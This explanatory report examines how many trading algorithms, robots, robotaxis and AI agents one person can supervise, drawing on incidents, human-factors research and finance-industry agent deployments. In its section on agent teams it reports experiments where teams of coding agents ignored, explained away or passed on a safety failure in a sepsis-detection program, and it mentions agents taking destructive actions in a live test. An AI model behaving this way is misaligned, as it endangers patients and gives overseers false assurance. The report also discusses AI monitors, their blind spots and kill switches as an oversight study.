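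To clear the 28 matters within 15 minutes, the firm would need six people, although one is enough on an ordinary day. Few firms would pay five extra people to wait for a rare emergency. They could borrow staff from other jobs, but the emergency may make those jobs busier too, as it did for the desk that was covering at Citigroup.

All 284 of Citigroup's alerts arrived in the first six seconds of the nearly 14 minutes that the algorithm ran. Reviewing them at three minutes each would have taken 14 hours. But they had a single cause, and one phone call to the trader could have settled them all. Software that groups related alerts can turn a burst like this into one matter, which helps far more than any realistic increase in staff. The risk is that a supervisor misses an unrelated fault that was grouped with the rest.

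Ranking alerts also helps and requires no extra staff. If one of the 28 failures is dangerous, a person working through them in random order takes about 40 minutes on average to reach it. If the software puts it at the top of the list, the person can start on it immediately. Citigroup recognised the need to rank alerts by value in its review of a 2018 incident, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority.

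### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use a similar measure, called fan-out, to estimate how many robots of the same kind one person can run. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. A robot's attention demand is the share of time a person must spend on it, or interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. Fan-out is 1 divided by attention demand.

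For example, a robot that needs one minute of instruction and then works alone for nine has an attention demand of one tenth and a fan-out of 10. Olsen and Wood later described in *Fan-out* how to measure fan-out in practice and use it to work out how much effort each interaction takes.

Fan-out is the number of systems the workload formula gives when the person is busy 100% of the time. In the trading example where each system needs three minutes of attention every ten hours, fan-out is about 200, compared with 140 when the person is busy 70% of the time. A person could supervise 200 only if the systems needed help strictly one after another.

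Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected for this in a study of people supervising several drones. Course slides from MIT list the three kinds of waiting they included:

- **Interaction:** the drone waits while the person understands the problem, solves it and carries out the solution.
- **Queue:** the drone waits while the person deals with other drones.
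- **Situation awareness:** the drone waits because the person takes time to respond to a new situation.

Waiting reduces fan-out because a waiting robot isn't working. If the robot in the example also waits one minute each time it needs help, and that minute counts as interaction time, fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5.

Cummings and Mitchell found that waiting still mattered when the drones were highly automated and people managed them by exception, stepping in only when necessary. This arrangement should shorten queues, but delays from lost situation awareness alone cut the predicted capacity by 36%. A predicted capacity of ten drones, for example, would fall to about six. The percentage comes from a drone simulation, so it may not apply to a trading desk, but traders and risk staff also need time to notice a problem.

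Other researchers have found fan-out too optimistic for different reasons. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, who worked with humanoid soccer robots, point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that it assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, argues that neglect time mixes up what the robot can do with how the person behaves. For instance, if a person is slow to return to a robot that needs help, an experimenter may record a long neglect time and overestimate the robot's independence.

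### How fast the harm grows

The harm from a fault is roughly how fast the system does damage multiplied by how long people take to detect the fault, understand it and stop the system. Giving each person fewer systems to supervise shortens only the part of that time spent waiting for someone to be free.

Suppose an alert takes 5 seconds to appear, and a person then needs 60 seconds to understand it and 10 to stop the system, for a total of 75 seconds. The table compares that person with an automatic limit that stops the system once it has lost $100,000.

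| What stops the system | Loss at $10,000 a second | Loss at $100,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| A person who is free immediately | $750,000 | $7.5 million |
| A person who is free after 7 minutes | $5 million | $50 million |
| A person who deals with 27 other failures first | $49 million | $494 million |

More staff can remove the wait, but they can't shorten the 75 seconds much. If the system gets ten times faster, the loss with a person in charge is ten times as large, while the automatic limit still caps the loss at $100,000. With a real limit, the loss would go slightly over that amount because some orders would already be on their way to the market.

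A limit works only if the harm shows up in the number it measures, and at Two Sigma it apparently didn't. A limit also can't separate mistakes from unusual trades that a client wants. People are therefore most useful for handling faults that develop slowly or that nobody foresaw, and for deciding when a stopped system can safely restart.

### Long watches and false alarms

The workload formula treats a person as equally alert all day. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one a second, and press a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth.

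Monitoring staff have an easier task than Mackworth's participants because software usually alerts them to problems. His result applies more directly to faults that don't raise an alert, such as a growing position shown only on a screen, as at Knight.

Firms that assign fewer systems to each person for safety give that person more time for each matter, but may also make them less alert when one arises. A person supervising 140 reliable systems settles 14 matters an hour, while a person supervising only 7 settles one about every 86 minutes and has little to do in between. Giving the second person other work could help, provided they can drop it at once.

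False alarms take up time even if people dismiss them quickly. In the example with 140 systems per person, suppose each system also raises 0.9 false alarms an hour and each takes 30 seconds to dismiss. Each system then needs 45 seconds of attention an hour instead of 18, so one person can supervise only 56. To supervise as many systems as before, the firm could either employ two and a half times as many people or improve its alerts.

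Alarm fatigue can be severe in hospitals. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from monitors at 77 intensive-care beds. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

When many alarms are false, people ignore some of them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), using alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be genuine. If people answer a quarter of the alarms and can't tell which are real, they miss three-quarters of the real ones. Ignoring alarms is a reasonable way to save time when most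 are false, so telling staff to pay more attention is unlikely to stop it for long.

### Over-trust and loss of skill

Better automation can also make people worse at catching its errors. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which people did two flight-simulator tasks by hand while software monitored the engine gauges for faults. People caught about 33% of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to monitor the gauges caught nearly all of the missed faults, which suggests that competing work was a large part of the problem.

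Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a similar effect in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students with a computer aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. An aid may still improve results overall if it catches enough events that people would otherwise miss. But a firm's software and staff aren't independent checks if the staff mostly look at what the software flags.

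The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). People lose skills they rarely use, so an operator who has spent years watching a reliable system may be out of practice when it fails. The operator also tends to take over after something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. As a system improves, each person can supervise more copies of it but gets less practice doing the work manually.

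Later studies partly support Bainbridge. Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well but had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. The mental skills probably matter more for someone overseeing trading algorithms.

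A study from Polish hospitals found a larger decline. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the decline.

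Regular practice can slow the loss of skill, but it takes staff time. If each person spends two hours of a 40-hour week on simulated failures, a team of 20 loses the equivalent of one full-time supervisor.

### One robotaxi assistant for 43 cars

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. The number on the road per assistant was presumably lower, since some of the fleet would have been charging or under repair.

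A car requests advice from an assistant when a situation is ambiguous, and it can reject that advice. The assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. An assistant might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, also from February 2026. This typically takes seconds, and the assistant then returns to a shared pool. A more senior team in the United States handles collisions and deals with the police. Counting only the assistants also leaves out the staff who talk to passengers and retrieve stranded cars.

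Waymo's cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for every hour that an assistant was on duty. If every ride produced one request that took a minute, the assistants would be busy 57% of the time. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies the senator asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their assistants step in.

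Even the number of requests would overstate the work, because Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. Waymo decides how many assistants it needs by forecasting requests by city and time of day, rather than by using a fixed ratio of assistants to cars. It expects fewer requests per mile as its software improves.

Quick answers can also be wrong. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Waymo's cars are supposed to reject unsafe advice, but this one didn't.

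### The San Francisco blackout

When a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's cars asked for help at once. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the surge in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced these checks when its service was new and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet.

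In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, not all of them at dark traffic lights. Requests for help rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes later. If all 829 cars had sent requests at once and 70 assistants had been free, each would have had about 12 requests to handle. At 30 seconds per request, the last cars would have waited about six minutes, and many would then have reached another dark light.

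Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the disruption an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). The workload formula supports this, since the cars were following a cautious rule that the company didn't have enough staff to support during a blackout. Handling time may also have risen, because some stalled robotaxis were blocking others (Stanford CIS) and staff might have had to move cars in a particular order.

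The city's emergency dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to hotline calls, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

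Stopping a robotaxi is also less effective than stopping a trading algorithm. A stopped algorithm leaves the firm with open positions, but a car that stops in a junction can block traffic until someone moves it. SFMTA received the most reports of problems between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says its vehicles are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, if no assistant responds. If that works, a long wait for an assistant delays the freight but doesn't create a danger.

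After the blackout, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can now also mark an area as having a power failure, so that cars there request help less often. This lowers the intervention rate when it would otherwise jump, and is probably cheaper than keeping hundreds of extra assistants on standby. But it only helps with power failures. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at once in Wuhan, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

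Waymo had about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October 2026 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). With 70 assistants on duty, each would cover about 60 vehicles. A larger fleet with a larger shared pool of assistants can run with more vehicles per assistant on ordinary days, because requests from many cities even out. But with more cars in each city, more of them will send requests for help at once in the next blackout.

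## AI agents in trading firms and the people who supervise them

By late 2026, banks and investment firms were using AI agents for research, coding and back-office work. Where firms have described how an agent handles money, a person usually approves the trade or payment. This makes supervising an agent a different job from supervising a trading algorithm or a robotaxi, where people step in for exceptions. With many of these agents, a person checks everything they produce.

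Estimates of AI adoption depend on how adoption is defined. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in November that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production. A KPMG survey from June found that 51% of banks were piloting agents, according to *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026). A tool that only summarises reports could count towards the first figure, and a small trial towards the second. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises scepticism about such claims because adoption has no clear definition. Sources also disagree about the status of the roughly 220 AI "solutions" that BNY, a large New York bank, had in spring 2026. American Banker's *BNY CEO says AI is a jobs creator, not a destroyer* describes them as in development, while PYMNTS's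 *BNY Names New Executive Platform Owner for Payments/Trade Client Platform* describes them as in production.

### What the agents do and who approves it

Research agents carry little immediate risk as long as a person decides whether to act on their findings. Morgan, in *Tale of two halves*, reports that Ken Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel, said its agents do in hours or days what people with PhDs do in weeks or months. Citadel and two other large funds warn against relying too much on AI, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*.

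JPMorgan built eight agents that sort market conditions into four types and shift investments to match. Almazora reports that all eight beat a conventional mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds after adjusting for risk. But these results came from backtests, which apply a strategy to past data, in this case covering two decades. The underlying models' training data presumably included information about that period, which would inflate the results.

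In coding and operations, agents do more of the work themselves. AI wrote more than 40% of BNY's code in the first quarter of 2026. One of the bank's agents can find a flaw, write a patch and submit it to a manager for approval, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Another corrects addresses on international payments, for example by working out whether "York" is in Britain or South Africa, and passes each corrected payment to a person for review. Microsoft, which supplies BNY, reports in *The Making of a Frontier Firm* that a check that once took five or six minutes now takes less than 30 seconds. Microsoft gives no figure for how long the human review takes or how often it finds a mistake.

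Agents that can place orders mostly need a person's approval first. At the Swiss bank UBS, they can carry out trades and money transfers once a financial adviser approves the transaction. Morgan Stanley says its agents will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that AI-driven execution at Acadian, an investment manager, also works under human oversight. The software vendor Trading Technologies cites research by IDC and Microsoft in which only about 4% of financial institutions thought agents should operate with full autonomy.

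Small investors are getting agents with more freedom. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) reports that retail brokerages have begun to let agents trade autonomously for their customers. Eight members of Congress asked the SEC in June what protections were in place. According to Tearsheet, agents at the brokerage Robinhood can do research, build strategies and execute trades, and customers decide how much of this to allow. The broker's pre-trade controls still apply to these orders. But a professional desk has a trader and an independent risk function watching its algorithms, while a retail agent may have only the customer, who may be at work when it trades.

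Professional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in believing this. A standards body for wholesale markets expects AI to replace people in trading, and considers human accountability critical for that reason (Davidson, 2026, *Financial Body Warns AI In Trading Needs Human Oversight*).

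### Stated numbers of agents per person

Few firms publish both the number of agents they run and the number of people who supervise them, but BNY publishes more than most. It uses the term "digital employee" for software with its own login and a human manager. The figure for its payment operations comes from *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026), and the figures for the whole bank come from American Banker.

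Bracket22 is a trading firm with one human member, its founder Brian Kelly. The figures for the firm come from *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The hypothetical desk of eight agents, an engineer and a risk manager comes from a quotation in *AI could shrink trader roles*, in which the speaker asks whether firms would rather have that desk or ten traders. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) describes the research system.

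| Where | Agents | People | Agents per person | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNY payment operations | 9 | 1 | 9 | Digital employees under one manager, who also oversees thousands of people |
| BNY as a whole | about 140 | about 47,000 | 0.003 | Digital employees and all staff, most of whom supervise none |
| Bracket22 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Research agents and the owner, who makes every final decision |
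| Hypothetical trading desk | 8 | 2 | 4 | Agents and the specialists who would replace ten traders |
| Asset-allocation research system | about 50 | not stated | unknown | Agents in one design |

BNY's ratio of people to AI agents depends heavily on what is counted as an agent. A digital employee can be a bundle of several agents, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), and BNY can run several instances of the same one. PYMNTS also reports that more than half of BNY's workers were building their own agents. If that means half of all staff, and each has built only one, the bank has at least 23,500 unofficial agents, or 168 for every official digital employee.

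The manager's ratio of nine to one does not measure her workload either, because she has thousands of people to manage and presumably leaves most of the checking to them. BNY told investors in 2025 that AI would not affect headcount, but Picker and Shah report that people had done some of the digital employees' jobs a year earlier.

At Bracket22, one person, Kelly, supervises all four agents. He used to run a cryptocurrency fund with seven or eight employees, at an estimated cost of $5 million a year. He estimates that the agents cost $30,000 to $40,000 a year and believes he is at least ten times as productive. The case shows that one person can read the work of four research agents, but Kelly trades only his own money and has disclosed no returns, so outsiders can't tell whether the decisions are any good.

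Where the supervisor is known, there are fewer than ten agents per supervisor, compared with about 43 robotaxis per assistant at Waymo. The low ratios may only reflect how new the agents are. None of these firms reports how often an agent needs help or how long a person takes to check its work, and both figures are needed to judge whether each person could supervise more agents.

### Which trading controls carry over

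The comparison with trading algorithms works best when an agent trades through a firm's existing systems. LSEG, which owns the London Stock Exchange, imagines a trader typing an instruction to buy a currency without moving its price much. An agent then chooses the venue and decides whether to use an algorithm, while the execution systems stay the same. A-Team Insight reports a similar proposal from the technology firm Broadridge, in which predictable programs execute the orders and agents help traders set up and supervise them.

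Both companies are describing products they would like to sell, but the design has the advantage that every order still passes through pre-trade controls. A $4 billion limit on baskets would stop a mistaken order from an agent just as well as one from a person.

Most agents also do work that never becomes an order, and the controls fit that work less well.

| Control | On a trading algorithm | On an AI agent |
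|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Caps the price, quantity and value of an order | Works for trades and payments, but an email or a code change has no natural size |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of messages in a given period | Stops an agent stuck in a loop, but misses harm from a single action |
| Permissions | Restrict the instruments and venues | Restrict the systems and data, but not what the agent does inside them |
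| Staged release | Starts with small trades in the live market | Starts with a narrow task, but later requests may differ from those in the test |
| Stop function | Cancels open orders and blocks new ones | Prevents further actions, but may leave a task half finished |

BNY deals with the first problem by giving its payment agent only one task. Microsoft reports that the bank kept the scope narrow so that staff could trust and audit the agent's work. When an agent's actions are all of one kind, a firm can set limits on them almost as it would on orders, but each new kind of work makes those limits harder to write.

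BNY also confines each instance of a digital employee to one team, so that none has broad access to the bank's information. This resembles restricting an algorithm to certain markets. But an agent that answers clients needs permission to send email, and that permission also lets it send one client's holdings to another client. Limits on size or rate would not stop that message. The harm also has no market price, so the firm could not add it to a running total of losses and stop the agent at $100,000.

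BNY puts an agent through 16 steps of review boards, compliance checks and model evaluations before releasing it. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that such an approval can quickly go out of date. Most controls on trading algorithms assume that a program behaves the same way between reviews, but an agent may keep learning from new data, or a supplier may update the model it runs on. Every component can then pass its own checks while the whole system behaves differently. Two Sigma could at least have compared the live parameters with the approved ones. A firm that rents its model usually has no parameters to compare, so it would need the supplier to announce each update and would then have to repeat its tests.

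Checking an agent can also mean reading what it wrote. *The wittiest quant describes how AI is changing his job* (Davies, 2026) reports that Giuseppe Paleologo, head of quantitative research at the hedge fund Balyasny, used OpenAI's models on a problem he had tried several times to solve and got a report of about 35 pages. Reading it at two minutes a page would take 70 minutes, and checking the mathematics would take much longer. By contrast, a trader can usually tell within seconds whether an order is ten times too large. More capable agents may ask for help less often but produce longer and harder work, so the people supervising them can have fewer things to check but need more time for each.

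Many firms seem to have put agents to work before settling these questions. Wong (2026), in *Who's counting the agent army?*, argues that the number of agents is growing faster than the controls to manage them. Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of the finance professionals who answered their LinkedIn poll had no working governance framework for agents, but this is weak evidence because people chose whether to respond. Their count of public filings is stronger evidence. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, 24 reported a formal governance policy, though some of the other 51 may have one they did not mention.

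### Human review under load

Software development provides the best evidence of what happens when a firm relies on a person to approve each piece of work and the amount of work grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it.

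The company reached the target after ten months. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

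About half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment, both before and after. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

For every 100 pull requests at the start, the company had about 310 at the end. Based on the shares in the table, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more careful reviewing in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Part of that increase was deliberate, because the company began to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

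The extra work did not obviously lower quality. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and after an AI-written change they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. According to He and colleagues, these measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. The evidence also comes from only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

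Two other studies suggest the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", a group with stronger signs of automation. But that group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole gap. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 reviewers, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

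A trading firm should expect the same pressure on the people who approve its trades. UBS's agents already produce thousands of alerts a day for its advisers. An adviser who gets twice as many proposed trades can still approve them all by reading each one less carefully, and the records would still show that a person approved every trade.

Managers may also treat automation as a reason to hire fewer people. Karim Awenat, who leads a trading team at the investment manager Invesco, says in The TRADE's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress* that this has already left trading desks understaffed, especially at junior level. Awenat has an interest in larger desks, but a study by He and colleagues found a similar shortage of people to review work at a company with a generous AI budget.

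### Teams of agents and the safety lead

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of agents can behave worse than a single agent, though a supervisor may reasonably expect it to behave like several copies of one. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, comparing single agents with teams of one manager agent and eight coding agents running on the same model.

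In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. The researchers made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents built the program than when a single agent did. The test set had 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of them. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two.

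The teams fell short mainly because no agent took charge of the whole task. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they discovered the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap. Psychologists call this pattern "diffusion of responsibility" when it occurs in people, and it resembles Citigroup's "general understanding" that one desk would cover for another.

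The researchers then tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Naming one agent safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, worked better, though results varied by model. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager agent.

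In a second task, teams built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The combined remedy was again the most reliable, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, about three points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from a team's results on a different task.

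The safety lead in these experiments was an agent, so the experiments do not show that a human lead would have the same effect. They do suggest that a firm should make a person or agent responsible for the team's combined result and give them the power to fix it. If nine supervisors each check one agent's part of a program, all nine could approve their parts even though the program misses most sepsis cases. One person who tests the finished program could be more useful than all nine for catching this kind of fault.

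Agents can also cause problems that nobody anticipated. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a live test lasting several weeks in which autonomous agents took destructive actions.

### AI monitors in place of staff

If people cannot read everything that agents produce, a firm could have another AI model read it and pass on only the suspicious items. Suppose a firm's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, of which 20 contain a serious error, and a person needs three minutes to check each task. Checking them all would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour days. If an AI monitor flags 200 tasks, including 18 of the 20 with serious errors, two people could check the flagged tasks in a total of ten working hours.

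An AI monitor can also read as fast as agents write, and its attention does not fade during a long shift. The study by He and colleagues provides some support for the proposal, since AI reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end of the study and the share of reversed changes did not rise. The safety lead also supports it, because an AI agent caught problems that the rest of the team had missed.

In the example, however, 182 of the 200 flags are false alarms, so alarm fatigue may keep the two reviewers from catching all 18 errors. The monitor also misses two errors a day. A second monitor would reduce that to one every five days if it independently caught 90% of errors, but it wouldn't help if it ran on the same model and made the same mistakes.

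Shared blind spots are a realistic concern. Kelly keeps Bracket22's agents apart so that they form their own views, and one agent only attacks the others' reasoning, but 华尔街见闻 points out that agents with similar models and data may still share a blind spot. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, the reviewing agents ran on the same model as the coders and did not reliably close the gap. That may be partly because they shared the coders' weaknesses, but the safety lead also ran on that model and did better, probably because it had authority over the whole program.

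Using a model from another company should reduce the overlap, though models trained on much of the same text may still make some of the same mistakes. Hard blocks on a trading system avoid this problem because they do not depend on any model's judgement. Aldridge and Krawciw propose a kill switch that falls between these two approaches. It responds to signals of confidence inside the model, so it does not rely on the model's own report of its confidence, but it would miss an error that the model makes with high confidence.

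A firm also needs people to check how well its monitor works. In the example, 9,800 tasks a day go unflagged, and two of them contain errors. If staff spent five hours a day reading a random 100 of these tasks, they would find an error only about once every seven weeks. Planting known errors in the agents' work and counting how many the monitor catches would be quicker, but it would test only for errors that somebody has thought of. AI monitors could therefore greatly reduce the number of people who read routine work, but the firm would still need skilled people to test the monitor and investigate what it flags.

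### When agents at different firms trade alike

Even a well-supervised agent can be dangerous if many other firms have similar ones. Davies explains that firms using similar methods on the same data tend to buy the same things, which investors call crowding. If they all try to sell at once, there are too few buyers and they lose far more than they expected. Crowding was the problem Paleologo had given to OpenAI's models.

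As an example of crowding before AI agents, Aldridge and Krawciw point to August 2007, when forced selling by one or more large funds caused losses at many others that held similar shares but had no other connection. In their simulation of two trading agents, crowding raised the risk of simultaneous heavy losses from 39.2% to 79.3%. The simulation used invented data, so it illustrates how the danger arises but does not estimate its size in real markets.

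Agents may also learn to cooperate without being instructed to. Aldridge and Krawciw summarise simulations by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs that learn by trial and error sustained profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Prices became less informative and trading became harder for others. In later simulations, similar programs sometimes steadied prices and sometimes rode bubbles together, depending on the market. These programs learned by trading, so the results may not apply to a language-model agent that a firm has only instructed to trade.

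A supervisor at one firm would have little chance of noticing any of this. Each agent could stay within its limits and do what its owner wanted, much as the high-frequency traders' programs did on 6 May 2010. Adding staff, or an AI monitor that sees only that firm's orders, would not show the supervisor what other firms hold. An exchange or a regulator can see more of the market but may lack the power to intervene when no single firm has broken a rule. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, warns in *AI in Capital Markets* that interacting models can create feedback loops that amplify market stress, and asks whether authorities need new powers to act when that happens.
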